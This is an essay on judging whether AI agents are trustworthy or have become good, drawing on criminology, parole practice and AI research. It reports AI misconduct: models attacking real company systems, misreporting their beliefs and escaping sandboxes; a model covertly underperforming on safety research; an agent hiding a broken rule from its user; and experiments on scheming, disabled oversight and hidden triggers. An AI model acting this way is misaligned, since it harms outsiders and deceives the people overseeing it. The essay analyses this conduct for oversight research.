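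The answers also depended on who would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't see. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its plan in only 7%. As Anthropic points out, when two answers contradict each other, at least one isn't an honest report of what the model believed.

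The other models were more forthcoming. In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 first said that it was authorised to attack the company. When asked who had given it permission and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had none. The research model always admitted to at least some bias when an investigator described the bias and asked whether it was present. These concessions may not show honesty, because the questions were leading and a model that tends to agree with people would have given the same answers.

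Police officers give more weight to a confession that tells them something they didn't know and can check, such as where the stolen goods are. A judge should likewise treat a model's account of itself as a source of leads. Contradictions are also useful, since an agent that changes its story depending on the audience gives some evidence about itself whichever version is true.

### Looking inside the network

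Investigators can get evidence about an AI model that they couldn't get about a human defendant. They can record every number in the network as it works, although they can interpret only a little of what they record.

Anthropic used a tool that translates the network's activity at a given moment into a paragraph of English. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the translation contained a sign that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text contained none. A second tool compares the network's activity with the activity that usually precedes a given word. It detected traces of words like "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was calling the internet simulated than in comparable passages.

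This suggests that the model may have had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic rightly treats the evidence as weak. The translating tool's output is sometimes made up. In some of its answers to questions, the model was writing an argument for continuing, and the tool's output described the model as "building a justification for continuing". That phrase sounds damning, but it may only describe the text.

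Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that better tools wouldn't be enough. Researchers often look for beliefs by training a small program, called a probe, to tell from a network's internal activity whether the network is processing a true or false sentence. Even a successful probe wouldn't distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. For the length of a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what we accept varies with what we are trying to do. We therefore have to watch an agent in many contexts to tell whether it believes something or only accepts it.

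By that test, Mythos 5's idea that the internet was simulated looks more like acceptance. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. The model also held the idea more firmly after committing to a plan that depended on it. These findings came from comparing the model's behaviour under different conditions, as Friedman and Duede recommend.

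Comparing an AI's behavior across contexts will never expose a perfect pretender, which behaves well in every context that testers can construct. If anything does expose it, it will probably be internal evidence. That is a reason to improve the tools for gathering such evidence, even though they provide little conclusive evidence at present.

### Signs of concealment

An agent that hides what it has done must in some sense have information that somebody would object, so concealment is strong evidence that the agent was not merely negligent. OpenAI looks for concealment by counting covert actions, which it defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

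*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a LessWrong post, describes a possible example. An agent built on Google's Gemini 3 got an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning text, the agent recognised that an explicit rule applied and that it could comply by declining the task. It broke the rule anyway, left this out of its answer to the user, and reasoned about leaving it out. A commenter objected that summaries of reasoning are vague, and that anyone looking for something in particular can find quotations to support it. This objection would be much weaker if the researchers reported how often the same thing happened over hundreds of runs.

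An AI's concealment doesn't reveal its motive. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on safety research than on other comparable research, without telling its users. Marcus Williams, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thinks the simplest explanation is that the model found some of the work dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct the research but couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

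Suppose a nurse thinks a prescription is too strong and secretly gives half the dose. Her motive may be decent, but the doctor will draw the wrong conclusion about the drug, and nobody on the ward can rely on her charts. For the same reason, secretly underperforming is a serious fault in an AI agent, even if it does so on moral grounds.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four break-ins. This counts only slightly in the models' favour. Mythos 5 wrote as though it were in an exercise whose goal was to break in, so it had little reason to hide what it did. It was also franker in its private notes, which suggests that it was not fully candid with its operators, even though it didn't hide its actions from them.

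### Why the verdict was recklessness

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless. The grades of fault help test whether recklessness fits Mythos 5. It published the malicious package on purpose, but it wasn't trying to harm outsiders, because everything it did was aimed at solving the exercise, and it gave up its original route once told plainly that the host was real. It also probably didn't fully know about the harm beforehand, since being told the host was real should then have changed nothing. But it had raised the possibility that the internet was real and had written that publishing would then be wrong, so this was more than a failure to notice the risk.

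A prosecutor could still argue that Mythos 5 knew the internet was real. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. The rule covers people who deliberately avoid confirming what they suspect, such as a courier who chooses not to look inside a suitcase. If Mythos 5 merely accepted that the internet was simulated, without believing it, the exception wouldn't protect it, and the case would depend on how likely it thought it was that the internet was real. Its answers on that point are too inconsistent to settle the matter.

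Recklessness fits the other models less well. Anthropic uses the word for a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm, whether or not the model registered the risk, but the law requires awareness of the risk. Opus 4.7 questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns, and usually held back when a banner raised the issue, so a court might call it negligent rather than reckless. The early version of Opus 4.6 looks similar, since only 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that it might be attacking an unrelated party.

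The research model looked best because it stopped without being told. But when Anthropic reran it from the moment it recognised the company, it stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. A judge who saw only the original transcript would have overestimated its restraint.

### The judge was also the maker

Anthropic's July report cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, Anthropic withdrew that description and admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

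Anthropic deserves some credit for revising its verdict against its own product. But it was investigating a product it sells, and it chose the questions, designed the tests, and used AI models to grade most of the results, which its staff couldn't check in full. Its own conduct was also at issue. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released the version trained without these exercises, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. An outside judge would want to examine that decision as closely as the model's behavior.

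Anthropic has taken steps that let others check its work. It published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with access to more transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

### The lesson of the signing apes

Even an independent judge could be wrong to attribute any intentions to an AI. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

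A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers who raised her like a child recorded her most impressive combinations, but didn't work out how many would have occurred by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest sentence was a jumble of sixteen signs asking for an orange. Nim may have learned only that he would get food if he kept signing.

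Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in much of the work on scheming. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models as knowing and wanting things without ruling out more ordinary explanations. In one experiment, researchers told a model that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They then let it discover that its developers had a different goal, and classed it as scheming when it disabled a means of oversight. That instruction was a much more obvious hint than any Nim's trainers gave him. Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems might scheme, and they want stricter methods because they take the danger seriously.

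Anthropic's assessment meets some of these demands. It began with a few alarming transcripts selected from an enormous number, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. But it compared edited transcripts with unedited ones, and the model's reading of the evidence with that of fresh copies. It also tested a more mundane explanation, that Mythos 5 continued mainly because it was already doing so. Anthropic calls this "momentum", a word that attributes no intentions to the model. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

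The usual defence of talking about intentions is that it helps us predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the best way to predict a chess program's next move is to treat it as wanting to win and knowing the rules, since nobody could work the move out from its circuits in time. On this view, we are entitled to say that a system has an intention when saying so predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. The ape researchers' claims failed this test because the grammar they predicted didn't appear.

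An explanation in terms of intentions can fail this standard. In July, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. If so, stronger signs that the systems were real should have made it attack less, but they didn't. Another explanation, that it noticed a risk and continued anyway, fits those results and also predicts misbehavior in other tasks that a model can't finish honestly. In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In blocked tasks from ordinary software work, it tried to get out of its sandbox 59% of the time, though Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, did so 70% of the time. These results only partly support the second explanation, because in every severely harmful run the model correctly treated something about its surroundings as fake.

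Recklessness and momentum also need different safeguards. If momentum explained everything, frequent reminders or a fresh start might be enough. The original incident came close to testing this when the software condensed the transcript late in the run to save space. The share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems rose from almost zero to about 40%. But in the run itself, it kept preparing a second malicious package until its time ran out.

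## What would show that an AI has become good

An AI can only have become good if it used to be worse, so a judge needs evidence from before and after the supposed change, and some reason to think that the AI itself changed rather than its luck or opportunities. Employers and parole boards face the same problem with people who have criminal records, and criminologists have measured how much a period of good behaviour should reassure them.

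### How long people take to earn back trust

A man of 40 who committed a burglary at 18, and nothing since, will still lose many jobs to a background check. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, tried to find out when an employer could reasonably stop worrying. They used the records of 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980 to track new arrests over the next 25 years. They calculated the hazard rate, the chance of a new arrest among those who have not been rearrested so far. This rate falls as the years without an arrest add up, and eventually meets the arrest rate of other people the same age.

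| First arrest | Clean years until the risk matched that of others the same age |
|---|---|
| Robbery at 16 | 8.5 |
| Robbery at 18 | 7.7 |
| Robbery at 20 | 4.4 |
| Aggravated assault at 18 | 4.3 |
| Burglary at 18 | 3.8 |

This standard is lenient, because the general population includes people with very recent arrests. In *Potential of Redemption in Criminal Background Checks* (2010), Blumstein and Nakamura add a stricter standard, which is met when the risk comes close to that of people with no arrests. An employer has to decide how close the risk must be.

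Later work supports the general pattern but disagrees about young offenders. Hanson's *Long-Term Recidivism Studies Show That Desistance Is the Norm* (2018) puts the time needed at about ten years for adults and five for juveniles, whereas in the New York robbery figures the youngest offenders needed longest. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) used conviction records covering more than a million people in North Carolina. After enough time without a new conviction, even people who started with the highest risk looked much like those who started with the lowest. The paper therefore proposes a "reset principle", under which a background check should estimate the risk a person poses today rather than at their last conviction.

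A period without convictions can still mislead. *Once convicted* (Shapland, 2022) reports on 113 young men in Sheffield, most of whom had long records. Over the following ten years they generally continued to be convicted, but with major gaps. Anyone who met one of them during a gap might have thought he had reformed.

A group's hazard rate can fall even if nobody in it has changed. Suppose 1,000 people have one arrest each. Half will never offend again, and the other half have a 30% chance of a new arrest every year, however long they have stayed clean. The risk for the whole group is 15% in the first year. After five years, only about 84 of the risky half are still clean, so the average risk among the 584 clean people is 4.3%. After ten years it is 0.8%. The average falls because risky people are rearrested and drop out of the clean group, leaving mostly people who were safe from the start.

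Real offenders also change. Blumstein and Nakamura cite evidence that getting older, a stable marriage and a steady job make people more likely to give up crime. An employer may not care whether an applicant reformed or was never much of a danger, but a judge who wants to know whether an agent has *become* good has to tell the two apart.

### What parole boards look for

A parole board must decide whether to release a prisoner before it can see what he does with his freedom. In England and Wales, the board may release him only if it is satisfied that he no longer needs to be confined to protect the public, according to the Parole Board's *Victims and survivors of crime* (2026). The Parole Board's *How we make our decisions* adds that a released prisoner may still pose some risk, as long as it is small enough to manage.

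Parole panels ask what led to the offence and whether the prisoner has dealt with it. The Parole Board's *Decision Making Framework Guidance*, in an edition since replaced, lists the evidence of change they consider, including how he responds to things that used to set him off, whether he uses the skills he has learned, whether he takes responsibility, and how open he is with the people supervising him. Good conduct in prison counts, but it is weaker evidence of change in a man whose violence always followed drinking, because he has had few chances to drink there.

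These questions apply to an AI system better than the criminologists' years do, because a network doesn't mature with time, but its developer can alter it overnight. The shop's agent might stop lying about refunds between Monday and Tuesday, a change that could take a person years, and another update on Wednesday might undo it. The reset principle therefore matters even more for AI than for people. Nobody has followed thousands of retrained models to see how many relapsed, as researchers did with the 88,000 New Yorkers, so a judge has no curve showing how many clean trials are enough.

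The judge has some advantages over a parole board. She can put the old and new versions of the agent in the situation that produced the fault, hundreds of times each. She can also ask the developer what caused it. If the agent lied because its training rewarded closing complaints quickly, she can check whether that reward is gone, then test cases in which a lie would still close the complaint faster.

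### A dispute over whether models already know what is good

In a written dialogue with Gabriel Alfour in 2026, David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, argued that the leading AI models had already come to grasp what it means to be good. Dalrymple, who directs a programme on safe AI at the British government research agency ARIA, placed the change somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and said earlier models had only mirrored human values. Alfour, whose projects try to help people coordinate on slowing AI down, replied that no human or machine has discovered what it means to be good.

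Dalrymple thinks goodness is a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would arrive at independently. He compares it to integration in calculus, where he would expect aliens to use mostly the same tricks as we do. Until about 2012 he believed that a mind superhuman at everything else would be superhuman at morality too. Then AlphaGo and AlphaZero mastered board games without learning any morality, and he concluded that a system could have strategic skill without goodness. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to acquire strategic skill is to learn nearly every human concept, including goodness, and make them all more coherent.

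He agrees that the models often try to deceive their users. A student who has grasped differentiation can still get an exam question wrong, he says, but her mistakes follow a different pattern from those of a student who hasn't, and she is more likely to improve with practice. In a later dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he distinguishes between learning a concept, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when somebody is trying to prevent this. His argument depends on the first, which is close to what Lazar calls analytical competence. He blames much of the bad conduct on reinforcement learning for coding, which he thinks rewards a cheating personality, and on hostile instructions from the companies that use the models.

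Alfour replies that models regularly lie to him, both in conversation and when writing code, and he expects that a society of a million copies of Claude Opus would lie to him too. He also thinks that a discovery of goodness would have visible results. Whole classes of moral problems would have agreed solutions, as classes of integrals do, and we would know how to raise children well and run a democracy that works.

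They tried this on abortion. Dalrymple said that ending a pregnancy has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour answered that many people see serious weight in the first weeks, and that being able to survive is an odd place to draw the line when most babies wouldn't survive without their parents either. Dalrymple's best response, which came later, was that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. That shows goodness could be a natural concept even though we have no settled theory of it, but not that a language model has found it.

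### What each side accepts as evidence

Dalrymple thinks that question-and-answer tests don't capture goodness at all, and that existing benchmarks capture it badly. He learns something from realistic trials, such as having a model run a vending machine, but finds them hard to interpret without talking to the model. Conversation is his main evidence. He believes that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience, himself included, can get a pretty good sense of a new model in about two hours. He recommends giving different versions of a model the same conversation, or the same version different instructions, and looking for the explanation that best fits all the answers, rather than simply taking the model's word.

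Alfour also accepts impressions, depending on where they come from. He would respect one based on putting models in many real moral situations and recording whether they acted well. He would also respect one that agreed with the views of moral experts, or of someone both men considered exceptionally good. He wants every claim to be within one or two steps of something people can check.

Alfour gives little weight to the impressions of somebody who has spent years adapting to the thing they are judging. He thinks time spent with anything retrains the brain, and that intelligence doesn't protect against this. We come to expect whatever usually follows, we develop tastes, and we begin to imagine how our companion would react to our thoughts. The experiment in which a chatbot shifted 53 people's moral judgements without their noticing gives this worry some support. Dalrymple concedes much of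 this, and says he would have stayed away from language models if he had been trying to protect his own judgement.

In the later dialogue he describes what he has learned from direct investigation as non-transferable, so a jury can hardly use it as it stands. But a jury could test the investigator. A tea merchant can trust a taster who keeps identifying teas correctly in blind tastings, even if the taster can't explain his judgements. Experienced conversationalists could each spend two hours with 20 new models, rank them by character, and seal the rankings. Researchers would then measure how agents built on those models behave when lying is advantageous. If the rankings predicted the results better than ordinary tests do, even Alfour would have a reason to take them seriously.

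The two men agree more about how to use AI today than their theories suggest. Neither would let current models run critical systems unchecked, and Dalrymple would require mathematical proof that any software the models wrote for those systems did what it should. They disagree about what to do next. Dalrymple thinks letting models improve themselves now offers the best chance of a good outcome, although he puts the remaining risk at 5% to 8% and calls that unacceptable. Alfour thinks it is irresponsible to bet the future on reasoning so far from anything people can check.

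### When the experts have been persuaded

Ivan Vendrov saw a dilemma in Dalrymple's change of mind. Dalrymple used to be among the people who best understood the danger from advanced AI. If he is wrong now, language models have convinced one of the hardest people to convince, which is very bad news. If he is right, the central technical problem of AI safety is more or less solved.

Both halves are a little too strong. Somebody who still sees a 5% to 8% risk doesn't think the problem is solved. Dalrymple could also be wrong without the models having fooled anyone on purpose, since people who devote years to a subject often grow fond of it. The truth may be in between, with models that have an excellent grasp of ethics in long, thoughtful conversations but still cheat on a coding task.

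A judge needs to know how likely such a conversion would be if the models weren't good. Suppose 1,000 hours with a good model would win over 60% of experts like Dalrymple, and the same time with a merely eloquent one would win over 50%. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so hearing that an expert has been won over should raise her confidence that the models are good from 50% to only about 55%.

Dalrymple recommends that some people avoid language models entirely, in case the models are distorting everyone else's judgement. He especially wants this group to include people who are very moral and mentally healthy, so that they can help approve whatever account of goodness emerges. Alfour doubts that we could identify very moral people without a wider society to compare them with.

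People who avoid AI models could serve as a control group for the jury. They could judge records of what an agent did, with the agent's own writing removed, and the jury could compare their verdicts with those of regular users. A large difference would show that contact with the models was affecting the verdict. It wouldn't show which group was right, because people who avoid the models also know less about them.

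### What training adds

Dalrymple also appeals to evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suggests that training on one narrow task can change something like a model's whole character. If a bad character can spread this way, perhaps a good one can too.

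Researchers have found part of the mechanism. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared models before and after such training and identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to badly behaved characters. One "toxic persona" pattern predicted whether a model would become broadly misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that strengthening individual patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and that misaligned models could be brought nearly back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, they found stories of villains and domination.

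Models can misbehave in different ways, though, so a single scale from good to evil would be too simple. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on wrong advice makes them recommend harmful things. A model can also become more honest and still give misaligned answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty. One method raised the honesty score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of the model's answers were still misaligned.

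In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether training a model to behave well in one area improves its behavior in others. They began with a version of Mistral 7B, a small model, that would help with anything. They trained it on 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness and 500 of good responses to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The model then did better on a general safety test, including on kinds of harm they had removed from the training examples.

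They wrote four versions of the good responses, each following a different constitution: one based on consequences, one on duties, one on virtues, and one on an AI's subordination to humans. All four versions made the model safer in general. The models also adopted the outlook of the constitution behind their training. For example, a model trained on consequentialist responses to a single kind of request agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

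This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that improvement spreads, but it supports Dalrymple's view less than it first seems to. Four rival conceptions of ethics all spread, as we would expect if models can pick up any character familiar from human writing, so the models needn't have converged on goodness. The sample response that Del Pinal and colleagues print is a refusal to someone planning to steal from a shop. A model could learn from such examples to refuse anything that sounds suspicious, which would raise its safety score without making it kinder.

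Good early training also seems to offer little protection later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a model that was given extra text about well-behaved AI while it was first learning language. The model started out better behaved than the others, but narrow bad training still corrupted it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accept that the spread of good behaviour is mildly good news. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give two reasons not to rely on it. First, the pattern inside the network may only resemble goodness. It might give too much weight to social consensus, for example, and a very powerful system that pursued it single-mindedly could do terrible things. Second, a system can have a concept of goodness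 without being driven by it. Today's models swap characters easily, so Yudkowsky and Soares want to know what selects the character, and they can't learn that by watching one character behave well, however often it does.

### Whether retraining changes the agent or its display

Developers who find a fault in a model usually train it further on examples of good behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred such examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues have since shown how a model repaired this way can seem better than it is.

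Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were ordinary and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model appeared perfectly well behaved on the standard questions, but it had learned a bad character that emerged in contexts related to the sea. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, even though they weren't about recipes.

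They then used up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation to try to repair models that had already learned to write insecure code. The repaired models could pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers when the prompt shared some feature with the original training data, such as a request to format the answer as Python code.

Another common remedy is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed, so it doesn't learn to play a bad character. Dubiński and colleagues found that this too could leave a hidden trigger. GPT-4.1 had learned to write insecure code for users who said they wanted it for teaching. It seemed to behave normally until a test question mentioned an educational purpose. In other experiments, even an instruction with the opposite meaning could bring out the bad behaviour if it was worded like the one used in training.

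The remedies often reduced misbehaviour even when the trigger was present, but a judge could easily miss what remained. If one prompt in 1,000 mentions the sea, and the model misbehaves in 5% of those cases, it has about a 61% chance of getting through 10,000 ordinary prompts without failing. To find the fault, she would have to ask about triggers, as a parole board does. For that she needs to know what the model learned from, and usually only the developer can tell her.

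*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The tester puts the system under sustained pressure, then removes the pressure and observes what behavior the system returns to. A system with good dispositions should return to whatever conduct suits the situation, while one that merely complies should return to whatever its tests rewarded. For example, if a customer spends an hour bullying a shop's AI agent into promising refunds it can't give, the tester would look at how the agent responds to the next polite question. However, a model may return to its default character simply because training made it the default, whether or not that character is good.

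### Observations that would tell a good agent from an imitator

A skilled imitator has learned how good agents behave but doesn't respond to the reasons they act on. It need not have a hidden plan. The following observations should occur at different rates in good agents and skilled imitators.

1. A good agent's mistakes should fall mainly on hard cases, such as whether to refund a customer who broke the lamp herself but was following bad instructions. An imitator should also fail on easy cases that merely look unusual. The direction of the mistakes matters too. If 18 of an agent's 20 mistakes favour the shop, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce a result that lopsided only about once in 5,000 times. But customers complain when they get too little money and keep quiet when they get too much, so even an honest agent's known mistakes may look one-sided. And the coherence studies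 found that wording sways nearly all models, so a strict judge would fail every one of them.

2. When developers correct a good agent for lying about refunds, it should also become more truthful about warranties and delivery dates. An imitator may fix only the lie they caught, or replace it with a subtler one. The weakness is in the judge. If she stops finding lies, the agent may have stopped telling them, or it may have become better at lying than she is at noticing. Improvement can also spread widely and still vanish when an old trigger returns, as the fishing trip showed.

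3. A good agent should sometimes be honest when honesty costs it something, for example by reporting its own hidden mistake although this means failing the task. Bushway and Apel (2012), in *Signaling Perspective on Employment-Based Reentry Programming*, make a similar point about former prisoners. Finishing a voluntary work programme can tell an employer that somebody is committed to going straight, even if the programme taught him nothing, because less committed people tend not to finish. This works only if the signal is harder for the wrong people to send. We don't know what, if anything, is costly to an AI model, and a model has no choice about completing its training.

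4. In an unfamiliar case, an imitator has no example to copy, while a good agent can still work from what matters. But it is hard to find a case that is truly unfamiliar to a system that has read so much, and an imitator may be good at guessing what the judge would like. The stranger the case, the less sure anyone can be of the right answer. Alfour thinks that human morality itself fails badly outside ordinary experience, in which case the judges might mark down an agent for seeing further than they do.

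All these observations become weaker evidence when developers train for them. Suppose good agents confess to a hidden mistake 60% of the time and imitators 20%, so a confession has a likelihood ratio of 3. A developer who rewards confessions might raise the two rates to 95% and 90%. Customers would benefit because far more mistakes would come to light, but the ratio would drop to about 1.06, and the judge would learn almost nothing about the agent from a confession. She therefore needs some tests that the developer has never seen.

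## How sure a judge should be, and who decides now

Even with tests the developer has never seen, a judge can't be certain that an AI agent is good. She can only estimate the probability, and whether it is high enough depends on what she is deciding and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Setting the standard from the costs

She can go wrong in two ways. She can trust a bad agent, which costs C₁, or distrust a good one, which costs C₂. If p is the probability that the agent is good, trusting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, because the loss comes only if the agent is bad. Distrusting it has an expected cost of pC₂. She should trust the agent when

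(1 − p)C₁ < pC₂, which rearranges to p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

If trusting a bad agent does as much harm as distrusting a good one, a judge should trust an agent only when the probability that it is good is above 50%. If trusting a bad agent does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

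Suppose a judge is 91% sure that an agent is good, and two organisations want to use it. A clinic would have it draft letters, which a nurse would read before sending. An electricity company would have it run a power grid by itself.

| | Drafting letters | Running the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trusting a bad agent | £2,000 | £10 billion |
| Cost of distrusting a good agent | £8,000 | £10 million |
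| Threshold | 20% | 99.9% |
| Expected cost of trusting it, at 91% | £180 | £900 million |
| Expected cost of distrusting it, at 91% | £7,280 | £9.1 million |

The same evidence is enough to justify trusting the AI with the letters, but far from enough to justify trusting it with the grid. Nobody could estimate the cost of a national blackout to the nearest billion pounds, but the estimate doesn't need to be that precise. If the blackout cost £1 billion instead of £10 billion, the threshold would still be 99%.

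A judge should trust the agent when the odds that it is good exceed C₁/C₂, which is 1,000 to 1 for the grid. Suppose she has ruled out everything except a perfect pretender, and so is 91% sure that the agent is good. Her odds are 10 to 1, and more clean trials won't improve them. To reach 1,000 to 1, she would need another kind of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 100.

A jury's approval wouldn't close the gap. By rough estimates, American criminal juries acquit 75% of innocent defendants and 14% of guilty ones. If a panel judging AI agents did equally well, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 and raise a judge's confidence from 50% to 84%, which is more than enough for the letters.

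Lowering the threshold is often easier than becoming surer of the agent. If engineers had to approve every change the agent proposed, a bad agent might do only £10 million of damage, and the judge would need to be just 50% sure. She would then be relying mostly on the engineers.

The answer also depends on whose costs she counts. Suppose the electricity company would bear only £50 million of the £10 billion loss, and the public the rest. If the company considers only its own money, its threshold is 50/60, or 83%, so at 91% confidence it will switch the agent on. Even an honest, careful company could make this choice if it left out the public's losses, which is a good reason not to let the company decide alone.

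### Praise, permission and power

Praise for an agent is a claim about why it did something in the past. If the claim is false, the praise is undeserved, but it does little harm unless people treat it as a reason to trust the agent with something else. Permission is for a particular job, and whoever gives it can take it back. I use "power" to mean control that other people can't easily take back. A judge who wrongly gives an agent power may be unable to correct her mistake, so C₁ has no obvious upper limit.

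An agent can earn one of these without the others. Kant's grocer can be fit to run a till without deserving praise for his honesty. An agent that owns up to a hidden mistake may deserve praise for doing so but still lack the judgement to manage a bank's reserves.

*Claude's Constitution* makes a similar distinction between permission and power. Anthropic expects to let AI systems, including Claude, do more on their own as trust in them increases. But it considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step, and wants to avoid taking it now. The constitution doesn't quantify how much trust each step requires, so a judge would still have to work out the downsides.

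*Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard proposal by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, suggests that AI systems should earn separate badges for particular moral competencies instead of a single score. Institutions could then require certain badges for high-stakes uses. The paper divides moral skill into expertise, sensitivity to moral issues, coherence between stated beliefs and choices, and openness about the values behind an answer.

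An experiment by Hubbard and colleagues shows why one score could mislead. In April 2025 they gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three kinds of choice, running each model 15 times. Some choices set a moral value against profit, such as workers' safety against higher production. The models rated these easy and always chose the moral value. Others set two moral values against each other, such as workers' safety against reducing pollution. The models rated these about twice as difficult, yet they chose the same side in 52 of 60 runs, whereas people split roughly evenly. The researchers compare this to crocodile tears, because the models seemed to agonise over decisions that they usually made the same way.

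That comparison is a little unfair. A doctor can find a decision painful and still make the same one every time, and 15 runs of one model are not 15 people with different priorities. The models may also have favoured whichever option came first. In choices between two non-moral goods, they mostly stayed neutral, but when they took a side, they chose the first option 26 times and the second three times. Still, people tend to trust an adviser who seems to struggle with a hard choice, so it would be sensible to test how a model talks about a decision separately from how it makes one.

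Badges would be a better basis for granting permission than a general verdict of "good". But a badge for noticing moral issues shows only analytical competence, which isn't enough reason for an electricity company to give an AI control of the grid. A badge would also lose some of its value as evidence once developers trained for it, as any test does.

### When the accused might be innocent

So far C₂ has included only what we lose by not using a good agent. But wrongly condemning the agent might also wrong the agent itself, as a false conviction wrongs an innocent prisoner. Nobody has shown or ruled out that AI systems have interests that this could harm. A judge who takes the possibility seriously should add to C₂ the probability that the agent can be wronged, multiplied by how bad the wrong would be.

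This makes little difference to decisions about power. Even if it made C₂ for the grid ten times larger, the threshold would fall only from 99.9% to 99%. Refusing someone a dangerous job also doesn't usually wrong them. An airline that turns down a pilot because it can't verify her training hasn't treated her unfairly, even if she flies very well.

The objection is much stronger when a judgment leads to more than refusing an agent a job. The judge might publicly call the agent a liar, or the developer might delete it or retrain it until little of its character remains. These acts need their own standard of proof, with the burden on the accuser. Developers can also limit the harm from some mistakes, for example by storing a condemned model's weights instead of erasing them, so that a later panel could reverse the verdict.

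But a persuasive agent could also raise C₂ by claiming to suffer, whether or not it can. The judge should therefore decide how much weight to give the possibility that the agent can suffer before she hears from it.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust given the evidence they have, even where Claude has better evidence about itself. A good agent could accept restrictions on those grounds, because it would understand that a bad agent might make the same protests. That makes the restrictions reasonable, but a good agent still loses something under them, as an innocent prisoner does even if he understands why the jury convicted him.

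### The maker's verdict

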